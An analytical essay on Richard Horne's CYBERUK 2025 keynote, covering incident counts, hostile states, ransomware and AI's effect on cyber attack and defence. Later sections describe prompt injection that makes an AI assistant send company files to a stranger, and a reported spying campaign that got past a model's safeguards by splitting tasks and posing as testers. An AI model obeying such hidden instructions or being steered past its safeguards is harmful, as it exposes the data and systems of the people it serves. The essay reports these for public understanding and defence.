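# Richard Horne's keynote at CYBERUK 2025 on hostile cyber activity, national security and AI

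## The speech and its setting

On 7 May 2025 Richard Horne, the chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave the opening keynote in Manchester at CYBERUK, the British government's annual cyber security conference. He said that the number of serious cyber incidents had doubled in a year and that hostile states were responsible for part of the threat. He also said that AI helps both attackers and defenders, and he asked organisations to become more resilient, meaning better able to resist attacks, keep working during successful ones and recover afterwards. A run of attacks on well-known British retailers had been in the news for a few weeks.

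### The NCSC, Horne and the audience

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that specialises in communications. It says its job is to help businesses, the public sector and individuals protect the online services and devices they depend on. Much of that work is publishing advice, but its incident management team also helps organisations that are under attack and contacts others that may not know about an attack. According to the NCSC's *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated", cyber chief to warn* (2024), the team sent 542 such notifications in the year to August 2024, up from 258 the year before. Almost half concerned the early stages of a ransomware attack, in which criminals use malicious software to lock or steal a victim's data and then demand payment. A warning at that stage gives the victim a chance to remove the intruders' tools before any data is locked.

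The NCSC is part of GCHQ, and some of Horne's claims rest on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check. Others rest on counts of cases his staff handled, which the NCSC publishes. The NCSC is not a regulator and can only advise companies to fix their systems, so a large part of Horne's job is persuading them to do it.

Horne came to the post from the private sector. He became chief executive in October 2024, according to Silicon UK's *UK Underestimates Threat Of Cyber-Attacks, Says NCSC Head*, taking over from an interim head who had run the organisation for much of that year. CYBERUK 2025 in Manchester was therefore his first as chief executive. He was still in the job in November 2026, when he gave *Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch* (2026).

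CYBERUK ran from 6 to 8 May. Plexal's *CyberUK 2025* (2025) puts attendance at 2,000 professionals; Plexal runs programmes for technology startups and hosted a zone at the event. The cyber security membership body ISC2 describes a mix of policy makers, government agencies, academics, technology vendors, education providers and practitioners' organisations. The speakers included David Koh, who heads Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, and Keiichi Ichikawa, Japan's deputy national security adviser. Two of the sponsors, Google Cloud and Akamai, also had keynote slots. Most of these people already work in or near security and needed little persuading that it matters, so Horne was probably also speaking to the company directors who would read about the speech the next day.

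Horne spoke on the same morning as Pat McFadden, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster and the cabinet minister responsible for cyber security. McFadden announced £16 million for cyber defence at home and abroad, promised a new National Cyber Strategy by the end of the year, and admitted that the government's own systems were not "bombproof". Press reports often combined the two speeches, so it takes some care to tell who said what.

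### The attacks on retailers

The recent attacks on Marks & Spencer (M&S), the Co-op and Harrods were on the minds of the audience in Manchester. M&S had stopped taking orders through its website and app in late April. The Co-op had shut down parts of its IT systems to contain the intruders, and some of its food shops ran short of stock. Harrods had restricted internet access at its sites.

On the day of the speech, the public knew little about how the attacks had happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Nationally Significant" Cyber-Attacks Have Doubled, UK's NCSC Reports* (2025) still called the three cases "suspected" ransomware attacks. McFadden (2025), in *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, called them "serious organised crime" and compared them to a protection racket, but did not name a group or describe the method. The best clue was a headline carried in Insurance Journal's *Britain to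 Face More Cyberattacks as AI Adoption Grows, Minister Says* (2025), for a report that the attackers of M&S and the Co-op had tricked IT help desks into resetting passwords. If that is right, the intruders first got in by deceiving people, which needed no unusual software or AI.

More details emerged over the following months. CPO Magazine (2025) lists the M&S and Co-op attacks among those that used DragonForce ransomware, and reports that the attackers stole tens of millions of customer records. The NCSC's next Annual Review, published in October 2025, opened with a letter from the chief executive of a high street retailer that had been through one of the attacks (Cyber Exchange, *NCSC publishes Annual Review 2025*, 2025). Horne's audience in May had none of this information, and the scale of the thefts makes the speech look better timed in hindsight than anyone could have known then.

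Horne said little about the attacks on retailers. In the passage quoted in LBC's *‘Nationally significant’ cyber attacks double since last year, security chief warns* (2025), he spoke of "the very real impacts that cyber attacks can have" on businesses and individuals in the last few weeks, but did not name the shops, as McFadden did. The government's stated view on 7 May was that the retailers were victims of crime, and neither man is reported to have said that a foreign government emptied the Co-op's shelves. A reader could easily get that impression, because most of the coverage of Horne's speech concerned Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

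### The order of the speech

Plexal gives the fullest account of how the speech ran. Horne welcomed the audience to Manchester, which he called "a city that is propelling the innovation we need for Britain's growth", and then moved through six subjects. With the main claim of each, as far as journalists and attendees recorded it, they were:

1. Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme of basic security controls. Plexal notes the subject without quoting him on it, but his argument for the scheme five months earlier had been that organisations with these controls make far fewer insurance claims.
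2. The scale of the threat. The NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents since September 2024, and twice as many of them were "nationally significant" (its label for incidents with a substantial impact on the UK) as in the same period a year before.
3. State adversaries. Some hostile states operate daily in the "grey zone" between peace and war, with China as the "pacing threat", the adversary against which a country measures its own capabilities, and with Russian cyber attacks directly connected to physical threats in Britain.
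4. AI. Attackers and defenders both have it, and both can use it to improve their game.
5. Ransomware. This was "probably the most pressing threat" across the UK, and the country should work towards a point where paying a ransom is no longer an option.
6. Partnership. Adversaries see the country as one interconnected system, so its defenders have to act together, as "a movement".

The evidence for this order is mainly one sentence in an attendee's summary. Infosecurity Magazine's report follows the same order, from the counts to the hostile states and then ransomware, but this is only weak support because journalists rearrange speeches freely.

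A few other remarks are hard to place in the speech's sequence. NCC Group's *Reflections from CYBERUK2025* (2025), written by a Manchester-based security consultancy, discusses the speech mainly for its comparison of cyber security to a tennis match in which both players have the latest equipment, including AI. A tennis player cannot choose the opponent's shots or the weather but can choose how to train, and Horne told the conference that organisations should likewise control what they can and prepare for the rest. NCC Group's staff took this as the practical message of the week and reported a shift away from what they called a "frozen deer mentality". ISC2 reports that Horne also gave offence a role in defence, pointing to the National Cyber Force, a joint body of GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence.

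### Where the wording comes from

The archived website of CYBERUK (2025) lists the keynote as a video, with a one-line description of cyber security as a contest for which everyone must be prepared. Plexal also embedded the speech in an article. The written record of Horne's words comes from journalists and attendees, who each chose different parts of the speech.

The press reports' quotations agree closely where they overlap. LBC, which ran a Press Association report, and Computer Weekly's *UK at risk of Russian cyber and physical attacks* have the same sentence about threats "manifesting on the streets of the UK", and the same list after it. On China, Infosecurity Magazine quotes Horne as saying the Communist Party has "a whole – vast – ecosystem" at its disposal, while Computer Weekly has "a vast ecosystem". Such small differences suggest that the reporters had a script or took careful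 notes, so the passages they quote are probably reliable.

Some of Horne's quoted remarks at CYBERUK were not made in the keynote. The conference programme also lists him as closing a later session on threats, and he took questions at a press briefing. His remark that cyber operations can provide reconnaissance for physical attacks, for instance, comes from the briefing. Infosecurity Magazine distinguishes the briefing from the keynote, but readers who find the remark elsewhere may not be able to tell where he made it.

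In a speech at the NCSC's London headquarters on 3 December 2024, Horne said that hostile activity in UK cyberspace had increased in "frequency, sophistication and intensity". The official text is *NCSC CEO’s speech to mark the launch of the NCSC Annual Review* (Horne, 2024). The phrase sums up his case very well, but none of the reports of the Manchester keynote by LBC, Computer Weekly, Infosecurity Magazine, ISC2, Plexal or NCC Group contains it. These reports quote only parts of the keynote, so he may have repeated the phrase there, but there is no printed evidence that he did.

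McFadden's speech makes this confusion more likely. He told the same audience on the same morning that AI would raise both the "frequency" and the "intensity" of attacks over the next few years. Those are two of the three words Horne used in December, but Horne was describing what had already happened and did not mention AI as the cause. He cited intelligence that the NCSC sees through GCHQ. McFadden was making a forecast, based on an assessment that the government declassified that day.

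Much of the Manchester keynote grew out of Horne's December speech, his first major speech in the job. In it he said that Britain was in "a contest for cyberspace" between people who use technology to improve their lives and people who exploit their dependence on it. His examples were the attack on the British Library and the attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, which showed how far healthcare relies on computers. He said that Russia's cyber attacks and physical sabotage went together. He also discussed China, whose state-affiliated hackers had broken into US telecoms networks, according to the American authorities.

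Horne then made the two judgements that reporters picked up. He believed that the severity of the risk facing the UK was being "widely underestimated", and he said that what had struck him most since taking over was a "clearly widening gap" between the threat and the country's exposure to it on one side, and its defences on the other. He attributed the gap to too few organisations putting into practice the guidance that the NCSC had published since it was founded. Such a gap can widen even if defences improve, as long as the threat outpaces them, so his remedy was largely to move faster. He wanted organisations to treat security as an investment in the business instead of a "necessary evil", and he supported new legislation to protect more services and supply chains. He also said that organisations often overlook the ability to keep operating and recover when an attack gets through.

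The keynote, given in Manchester in May, closely resembles the speech Horne gave in December to launch the Annual Review. Both mention Russian sabotage. In May, Horne described the contest as a tennis match, and he replaced December's "team sport" with a movement. The December speech doesn't mention AI, Iran or North Korea, or use the word "ransomware", although the Annual Review covered both AI and ransomware. The May speech includes all four.

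The larger change was in the evidence Horne offered. In December he asked listeners to accept a trend on the basis of intelligence they could not see. The accompanying review gave figures, 430 incidents in the year against 371 the year before, but he left them out of the speech. In Manchester he made the same case with incident counts and put them near the start. Counts make his case easier to check because they can be compared from year to year, but they are also narrower evidence. A doubling in nationally significant incidents bears on how often serious attacks happen and, through the severity label, on how much harm they do. It does not directly measure sophistication, and an attack can be very damaging without much of it, as at M&S and the Co-op, where the attackers reportedly deceived a help desk.

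## Rising hostile activity as a national security problem

When officials say hostile cyber activity is rising, they may mean that attacks are more frequent, that attackers are more sophisticated, or that attacks are more intense and do more harm. Horne made all three claims in December 2024. The figures he gave in Manchester are fairly good evidence that attacks were doing more harm, but weak evidence that they were more frequent.

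The NCSC had managed "more than 200" incidents since September 2024, which was probably not an increase. It handled 430 in the year to August 2024, and at that pace it would have handled about 290 more by 7 May. Since "more than 200" is only a minimum, the true number may have been close to 290, but the figure is no evidence that the total was growing. Horne's argument rested on the doubling of nationally significant incidents, and the significance of that doubling depends on how the NCSC grades incidents.

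### Severity categories

British authorities use a scale of six categories:

- **Category 1, national cyber emergency:** an attack that causes sustained disruption to essential services or harms national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life.
- **Category 2, highly significant:** a serious impact on central government, essential services, a large part of the population or the economy.
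- **Category 3, significant:** a serious impact on a large organisation or local government, or a considerable risk to central government or essential services.
- **Category 4, substantial:** a serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or a considerable risk to a large one or to local government.
- **Category 5, moderate:** an attack on a small organisation, or one that could affect a larger one.
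- **Category 6, localised:** an attack on an individual, or early signs of one on a small or medium-sized business.

According to Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks*, law enforcement leads the response to Category 5 incidents, and local police lead the response to Category 6 incidents.

"Nationally significant" refers to the upper part of this scale. The definition that Infosecurity Magazine printed with its report of the speech includes incidents that affect medium-sized organisations or pose a considerable risk to large ones, which is close to the wording of Category 4. If that was the threshold, a nationally significant incident could be one that seriously affected a single medium-sized company and that most of the country never heard about.

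### What the counts show

The NCSC's annual reviews cover September to August. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) gives the counts for the year in which Horne spoke, and Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) gives those for the year after. The shares and weekly rates below follow from these counts.

| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents handled | Nationally significant | Share of handled | Per week |
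|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | almost 2,000 | 430 | 89 | 21% | 1.7 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% | 3.9 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% | 1.5 |

The doubling Horne reported lasted for the rest of the reporting year. In the year to the end of August 2025, there were 2.3 times as many nationally significant incidents as the 89 of the year before. If those 89 were spread evenly, about 60 came before early May, so a doubling implies about 120 by the time Horne spoke. The remaining 80 or so would then have come in less than four months, at roughly five a week.

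The total number of incidents handled barely changed, from 430 to 429, so the number of less severe incidents must have fallen from 341 to 225. Attacks may have become more harmful. Or the NCSC's team may have been working at capacity, and taken on more of the serious cases while leaving more of the others to the police and private firms. A team at capacity would handle about the same number of cases every year, however many attacks there were. I doubt this explains the whole rise in serious incidents, because the NCSC would presumably have taken on most of the very serious cases in 2024 too.

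The highest categories are better evidence, since a Category 2 incident is hard to overlook. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* (2025) reports 18 highly significant incidents in the year to August 2025. There were 12 at the top end of the scale the year before, which McFadden described as three times the 2023 figure, so the sequence is roughly 4, 12, 18. These numbers are small, and only about half a dozen cases separate one year from the next, but the increases suggest greater intensity. Joseph Jarnecki works at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. In *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review* (2025), he says the rise added to the uncertainty about whether the UK's strategy was working fast enough.

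These counts don't measure the total number of attacks, because they leave out companies that quietly pay a ransom or never notice that someone has copied their files. The counts can also rise without any change in what attackers do, either because detection improves or because directors who have just read about M&S are more likely to call the NCSC. However, reports to the NCSC fell in the year that nationally significant incidents more than doubled.

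The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator to which organisations report breaches of personal data, provides a broader count. It recorded 1,371 cyber incidents between July and September 2026, the most in any quarter, according to *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* (Martin, 2026). The previous quarterly record and the annual record both dated from 2023, and 2026 was on course to beat the annual one. On this measure, reported incidents were not at a record level when Horne spoke in 2025, but they were by the summer of 2026.

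The NCSC publishes no count of attacks by sophistication. Constantin reports that most successful attacks in the 2026 review still used familiar methods, such as exploiting known flaws in internet-facing systems, using stolen credentials and tricking people. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, the misuse of valid accounts, or the exploitation of public-facing applications or remote services. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws for which a fix already existed. These attackers may still be skilled, since an intruder has no reason to risk exposing an advanced tool on a system that an older one will open. Some of the best intrusions are probably missing from the statistics.

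### The fall in 2026

The annual review that the NCSC (2026) published on 3 November 2026 makes the trend harder to interpret. Nationally significant incidents fell by about 60%, from 204 to 80, which is below the 2024 level.

That is hard to reconcile with what Horne had said in the spring. *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), from The Record, the news site of the security company Recorded Future, covers his speech at CYBERUK 2026 in Glasgow. He said that the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week and that the rate had held relatively steady since October. At that rate, there would have been about a hundred incidents between October and April, but the review's total for the whole year is 80.

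The two figures cannot both be right if they use the same definition. The NCSC may have raised its threshold for "nationally significant", or downgraded cases after investigating them. Horne may also have been repeating the previous year's average. A real fall is possible too, because the NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises that year, and a victim that removes an intruder early may avoid a serious incident. But a fall over the summer could not have brought the total down to 80 if there had already been a hundred by April. Until the NCSC explains the difference, it would be a mistake to read the 2026 figure as a 60% improvement. The discrepancy also casts slight doubt on the rise in 2025.

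At the launch of the review, Horne warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, mainly because AI makes old flaws easier to find. Martin adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of such flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

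### Why hostile states make it a security problem

Horne argued that cyber attacks are a national security problem because hostile states are behind some of them. The number of incidents alone would justify treating the attacks as a serious crime problem. Insurance Journal's *UK Cyber Security Chief Names China as Dominant Hacking Threat* (2025) quotes him as telling the conference that hostile states had "weaponized their cyber capabilities". He also said that some of these states operate daily in the grey zone.

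Deniability makes the grey zone attractive to states. A state can pay a contractor to carry out an attack, or route it through rented or hijacked computers in other countries so that the victim sees only those machines. To name the government responsible, investigators often need secret intelligence that they don't want to reveal, and by the time they have it the attacker may have been inside the network for months. Retaliation is then slow and open to dispute, so the attacker risks little. Many of the targets are private companies that run essential services, so a board's decision to put off a software upgrade can leave a hostile state a way into a power or telephone network.

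The public evidence behind this argument varied a lot from one country to another.

Horne called China the "pacing threat" and said its continued activity was a cause for "profound and profuse concern". By then Britain had publicly accused China of hacking the Electoral Commission and Members of Parliament, and officials had blamed it for a breach of armed forces personnel data. According to Insurance Journal, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that officials feared widespread, and probably successful, Chinese efforts to get into the networks of critical national infrastructure (CNI), the systems that services such as energy, water and health depend on.

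The Record's *Britain warns that China is becoming a ‘cyber superpower’* adds evidence from the United States, citing Salt Typhoon, a spying campaign against telecoms companies, and dozens of criminal charges against hackers working for the Chinese government. The charges described commercial hacking firms that sold stolen material and access to their targets' networks to China's intelligence services. This is good support for Horne's remark that the Communist Party has a vast "ecosystem" at its disposal. Denmark and France had also warned about spying on their telecoms sectors, but neither had publicly blamed China. In August 2025, after the speech, the NCSC and twelve allied agencies strengthened Horne's point with a joint advisory that linked companies in China to hacking.

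Most of these cases are espionage. They show that Chinese hackers can get into important networks and stay there, and a state with that access could use it for sabotage in a crisis. They don't show whether China intends to do so. In its 2026 review, the NCSC said that China highly likely intends to use AI against critical national infrastructure.

Horne's most alarming claim, and the one with the least public evidence, was that the security services had seen a "direct connection" between Russian cyber attacks and physical threats in the UK. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Insurance Journal gives a British example. The connection he described at the press briefing was reconnaissance, in which hackers gather information that helps someone else choose or reach a physical target. He added that other hostile actors were also combining cyber attacks with physical threats. A company could suffer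 this kind of attack without any of its computers failing, and might not connect the theft of its data with a later fire or break-in.

Horne had a stronger case on Russian espionage. He thought it almost certain that Russia would keep spying on Ukraine and its supporters to gain an advantage in negotiations. McFadden cited attacks and disinformation around Moldova's presidential election and promised £8 million for Ukraine's cyber defences and £1 million for Moldova's. Britain and the EU later blamed a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, for a more serious attack, on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. The NCSC said 500,000 people could have lost power if it had worked. The attack shows a willingness to cause physical harm through computers in a NATO country, but it doesn't confirm what Horne said about the streets of Britain.

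Horne seems to have said little about Iran and North Korea beyond calling them continuing threats. McFadden used North Korea, whose hackers are thought to have stolen $1.34 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024, to show how the line between some states and criminals has blurred. Reports of the two speeches give no comparable example for Iran, but the 2026 review describes Iran-linked groups as showing how cyber operations can cause indiscriminate disruption at scale.

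Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, told journalists at the conference that there were "other state threats out there". Infosecurity Magazine notes that Britain had not formally attributed an attack on its territory to any of them.

### How the press and the government treated China

News reports from the Manchester conference led on different points. Infosecurity Magazine and LBC led on the doubling of serious incidents, and Computer Weekly on Russia. Bloomberg, in a report also carried by Insurance Journal, led on China and noted that Horne had called Beijing an "adversary". The Record also led on China, but it put McFadden first and presented Horne as echoing him.

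McFadden told the conference that China was "well on its way to becoming a cyber superpower", with the sophistication, scale and seriousness to match. But he said that "disengagement economically from China is not an option" because the country is deeply embedded in supply chains and markets. He said the government would trade with China where that was in Britain's interest and "robustly defend" British cyberspace.

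The timing was awkward because Keir Starmer's government was trying to improve economic ties with Beijing, especially in finance, while the United States was raising tariffs on Chinese goods. Horne could call China an adversary without saying what trade policy should follow, because that wasn't his job. McFadden's answer is coherent, but it relies heavily on defence. If Britain keeps trading with the country whose cyber capabilities it most needs to keep up with, its defences have to be good enough to make that relationship safe, and McFadden admitted that morning that the government's own systems were not good enough.

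### Crime or states

Most of the harm that the British public could see in 2025 came from criminals. RUSI objected in October that year that crime, rather than hostile states, had done the most damage. Examples include the retail attacks and the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which reported direct costs of about £196 million. The NCSC said the Jaguar Land Rover attack was one reason the UK economy grew by only 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025. No publicly known state operation did comparable harm to the British economy that year.

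In the keynote, Horne called ransomware, which is mainly a criminal business, "probably the most pressing threat" across the UK, and China the "pacing" one. The two statements are compatible because ransomware gangs were doing the most harm at the time, while China had the capabilities that Britain would have to match if relations became much worse. Headlines about the "dominant" threat blurred this distinction.

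Visible damage may also understate the threat from states, because a spy who copies government files has good reason to leave the system working, and access to a power network does no harm until someone uses it. States and criminals can be hard to separate, too. McFadden spoke of criminals who routinely sell their services to states, and Security on Screen reports that the NCSC linked many of the 2025 incidents to either states or highly capable criminal groups. Still, the objection seems right about 2025. A warning about damage that hasn't happened yet needs strong evidence of access and intent, and much of that evidence is secret. An executive deciding what to fix first would have learned more that year from the M&S attack than from the remarks about the grey zone.

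In Glasgow in April 2026, Horne said that most nationally significant incidents now came from hostile governments. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* also quotes him on the "eye-watering level of sophistication" of China's intelligence and military agencies. In June, in RUSI's annual security lecture, he said that the NCSC had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem" in the year to May, and that about 75% of them were believed to be the work of states.

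These figures answer part of the objection, because they show that states now take up much of the NCSC's time. They are weaker evidence of damage. The Record quotes Horne as saying in the lecture that his agency was "regularly finding and stopping breaches", so some of the 150 or more incidents probably ended before they did much harm. Many of the CNI incidents must also have fallen short of "nationally significant", since the NCSC counted only 80 incidents of that severity in the year to August.

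Horne's 75% figure covers only incidents that the NCSC managed. Headlines gave it a broader meaning, and RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) presents it as a share of all attacks. An intelligence agency is more likely than an ordinary security firm to find foreign spies, and more likely to take on a case when it suspects their involvement. A ransomware attack on a water company may not be counted at all if the company recovers with a private contractor's help.

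The April claim is also weak because it describes the origin of incidents arriving at four a week, a rate inconsistent with the NCSC's own annual total. If the NCSC later removed or downgraded some of those incidents, the share traced to states could have risen or fallen.

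## AI as an advantage to both attackers and defenders

Horne seems to have spoken only briefly about AI in Manchester, as part of his tennis comparison. NCC Group's staff noted broad agreement at the conference that AI was unlikely to cause a "cyber armageddon" any time soon.

He gave a fuller version of the comparison in a 2025 interview for the American podcast *Cyber Focus*. Kauffman's *UK cyber chief urges persistence, partnership in digital defense* quotes him as likening AI to the move from wooden tennis rackets to composite ones, which was "an advantage to both sides". He added that anyone who stuck with a wooden racket would eventually lose. NCC Group's account of the keynote doesn't mention the rackets.

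### What the comparison assumes

Composite rackets gave no player a lasting advantage, because any serious player could buy one. The comparison fits AI only if attackers and defenders can both get it and use it about equally well.

Attackers can usually adopt a new tool faster than defenders. A criminal loses little when a tool fails, whereas a hospital that lets an AI tool change settings on its network has to be sure that it won't switch off something patients need. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several built-in advantages for attackers, who need only one success and choose whom to attack and when, while defenders have more bureaucracy and need more reliability. Defenders have advantages too, such as a software company's ability to search its own code for flaws before anyone outside has seen it.

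Tennis players also face one opponent at a time, whereas an attacker with AI can try thousands of organisations and persist only with the weakest. Some evidence of this comes from *Season 2, Episode 7* of the FBI podcast *Ahead of the Threat*, with Horne as the guest. The host, Brett Leatherman of the FBI's cyber division, said that Amazon's cloud business had tracked Russian groups that used AI to attack faster and on a larger scale, and that these groups moved on when they found basic protections in place.

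### The assessment and its probabilities

On the day of the keynote, the government released the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a declassified intelligence assessment. It uses the probability yardstick, a scale British intelligence analysts use to match each phrase to a range of probabilities. The table gives the ranges, with an example judgement for each phrase that appears in the assessment.

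| Phrase | Probability | Judgement in the 2025 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 5% or less | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | None |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks to 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same |
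| Likely | 55–75% | Capable open-source models make it easier to build similar tools |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI-enabled tools give more states and criminals the ability to break in |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI improves attackers' ability to exploit known vulnerabilities |

Small changes of wording matter on this scale. Tech Monitor reported that AI tools would "likely" improve attackers' ability to exploit known flaws, but the NCSC had written "almost certainly", which is at least 20 percentage points higher. The NCSC's own press release, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, overstated a different finding. It said AI developers will "almost certainly" put fast releases ahead of security, while the assessment described only "a risk" that they will.

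The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, identified social engineering (tricking people) as the area where AI would help attackers most, because a chatbot can write a phishing email without the spelling mistakes that often give one away. By May 2025 the NCSC instead thought the most significant development would highly likely come from using AI to find flaws in software and write code to exploit them.

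### Known flaws and slow fixes

Much of the increase in attacks that the NCSC predicted involves known vulnerabilities, which are publicly disclosed flaws that usually have a fix. When a software company releases an update, attackers can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw, then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to get in. They then scan the internet for systems whose owners haven't installed the update.

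AI can speed up each of these steps. The defender's work is harder to speed up because someone has to find every affected machine, check that the update doesn't break anything and perhaps take a service offline to install it. In 2025 the NCSC said that the time from disclosure to exploitation had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further.

Figures that Leatherman quoted from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches support part of this. Attackers got in through known flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, making such flaws the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Meanwhile, organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be under attack, down from 38%, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

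Leatherman also said that, according to Verizon, AI had cut the time from disclosure to exploitation from months to hours. That is hard to reconcile with the NCSC's statement that it was already down to days in 2025. The two organisations were probably measuring different things, so it is unclear how much of the reduction is due to AI.

A shorter time between fix and exploit also matters less to slow organisations than the NCSC's argument suggests. Suppose an exploit appears five days after the fix. An organisation that takes 43 days to install the fix is exposed for 38 days. If the exploit appears after five hours instead, the organisation is exposed for almost 43 days, about an eighth longer. An organisation that takes three days to install the fix goes from no exposure to almost three days. The number of attacks is a greater concern for the slow organisation, because AI lets attackers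 exploit more flaws against more targets.

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

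Real attacks therefore followed the fixes within five days. That fits the NCSC's description of 2025, but it doesn't show that the gap between fix and attack has shrunk any further. AI is known to have helped researchers find the flaws, but it is unclear whether the attackers used it too. The case may also overstate how well defenders usually do, because few flaws get this much attention, and a less publicized one might have stayed unpatched on many more sites.

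### The digital divide

The assessment seriously qualifies the tennis comparison. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It therefore judged that there would almost certainly be a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. It also expected AI tools for attackers to spread widely, so AI seemed likely to reach many attackers before it reached some of their targets.

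The wooden racket is often the result of old equipment and a small budget, although Horne made it sound like a choice in the podcast. In 2024, 28% of the British public sector's IT consisted of "risky legacy" systems, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. Legacy systems are outdated and difficult to update, and sometimes no fix for them exists, so finding a flaw with an AI tool does not in itself make them safer.

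Rob Joyce, a former White House cyber adviser and senior official at the US National Security Agency, made the same objection to hopes that AI would find and fix bugs before attackers could use them. "We suck at patching," he told a Google conference, according to TechCentral.ie. He thought Google and other large technology companies might fix their flaws quickly, but much of the world's technology has no support, or no one to install a fix.

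*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install updates. A small manufacturer, for example, might once reasonably have let its security fall behind because it thought it wasn't worth a skilled criminal's time. But AI makes each attack cheaper, so a target that yields little money can still be worth attacking.

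AI may also narrow the divide, because an organisation doesn't have to buy or understand it to benefit. A company that rents its email from a large cloud provider is protected by whatever AI the provider uses to spot intruders. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems and detect threats. Some AI companies also try to give defenders a head start. According to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, OpenAI has a version of one model built for defensive security work, which it offers only through a verified access programme.

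These benefits will probably reach sites such as power stations and waterworks last. Their operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, can be decades old, and the NCSC singled out poorly secured systems of this kind as likely to increase the threat to critical national infrastructure.

### Less skilled attackers and new targets

In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help novices most with phishing, and not at all with moving through a network once inside. A year later it expected skilled criminals to work on bypassing the safeguards of commercial AI models and sell the results "as a service", so buyers would need little skill.

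Criminals seem to be using AI more widely. In ITPro's *AI is now a ‘standard part of the attacker toolkit’*, an executive at the security company Forescout says that members of criminal forums mostly laughed at AI a year earlier, and that experienced members now recommend particular models and offer tutorials. This is one company's reading of what criminals tell each other, which is decent evidence that they are interested in AI but weak evidence that their attacks succeed more often.

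Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could widen access further. Ric Derbyshire of Orange Cyberdefense expects them to give many more attackers abilities that only well-funded groups used to have (Professional Security, 2026). Developers can't cut off an attacker's access to such a model, because the attacker runs their own copy.

The NCSC also warned that AI systems are targets themselves. The tennis comparison doesn't cover this risk, because a new racket doesn't give the opponent another target. In a direct prompt injection, an attacker types instructions that make a model ignore its rules. In an indirect one, the attacker hides them in something the model will read, such as an email or web page. If an AI assistant can read a company's mail and open its files, a hidden line of text in a message might make it send those files to a stranger. The NCSC thought it almost certain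 that attackers would exploit weaknesses like these as companies connect AI to more of their data and equipment.

### Automated attacks

The judgement on automation has been challenged the most. The NCSC called the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said skilled attackers would need to stay involved.

In November 2025, six months after the speech, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and posing as a security firm running tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions in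 each attack. The model also produced false information, including passwords that didn't work.

That campaign was close to the NCSC's forecast that skilled people would use AI to automate parts of an attack. AI did far more than polish phishing emails, but people still chose the targets and approved the main steps.

CERT-EU, which protects the computer systems of the EU's institutions, reports that in tests Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for flaws in part of the Firefox browser 181 times in several hundred attempts. The model's predecessor succeeded twice. But writing an exploit is only one stage of an attack.

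AISI tested whether AI models could carry out whole attacks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, it reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and the models did original security research to get through it. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

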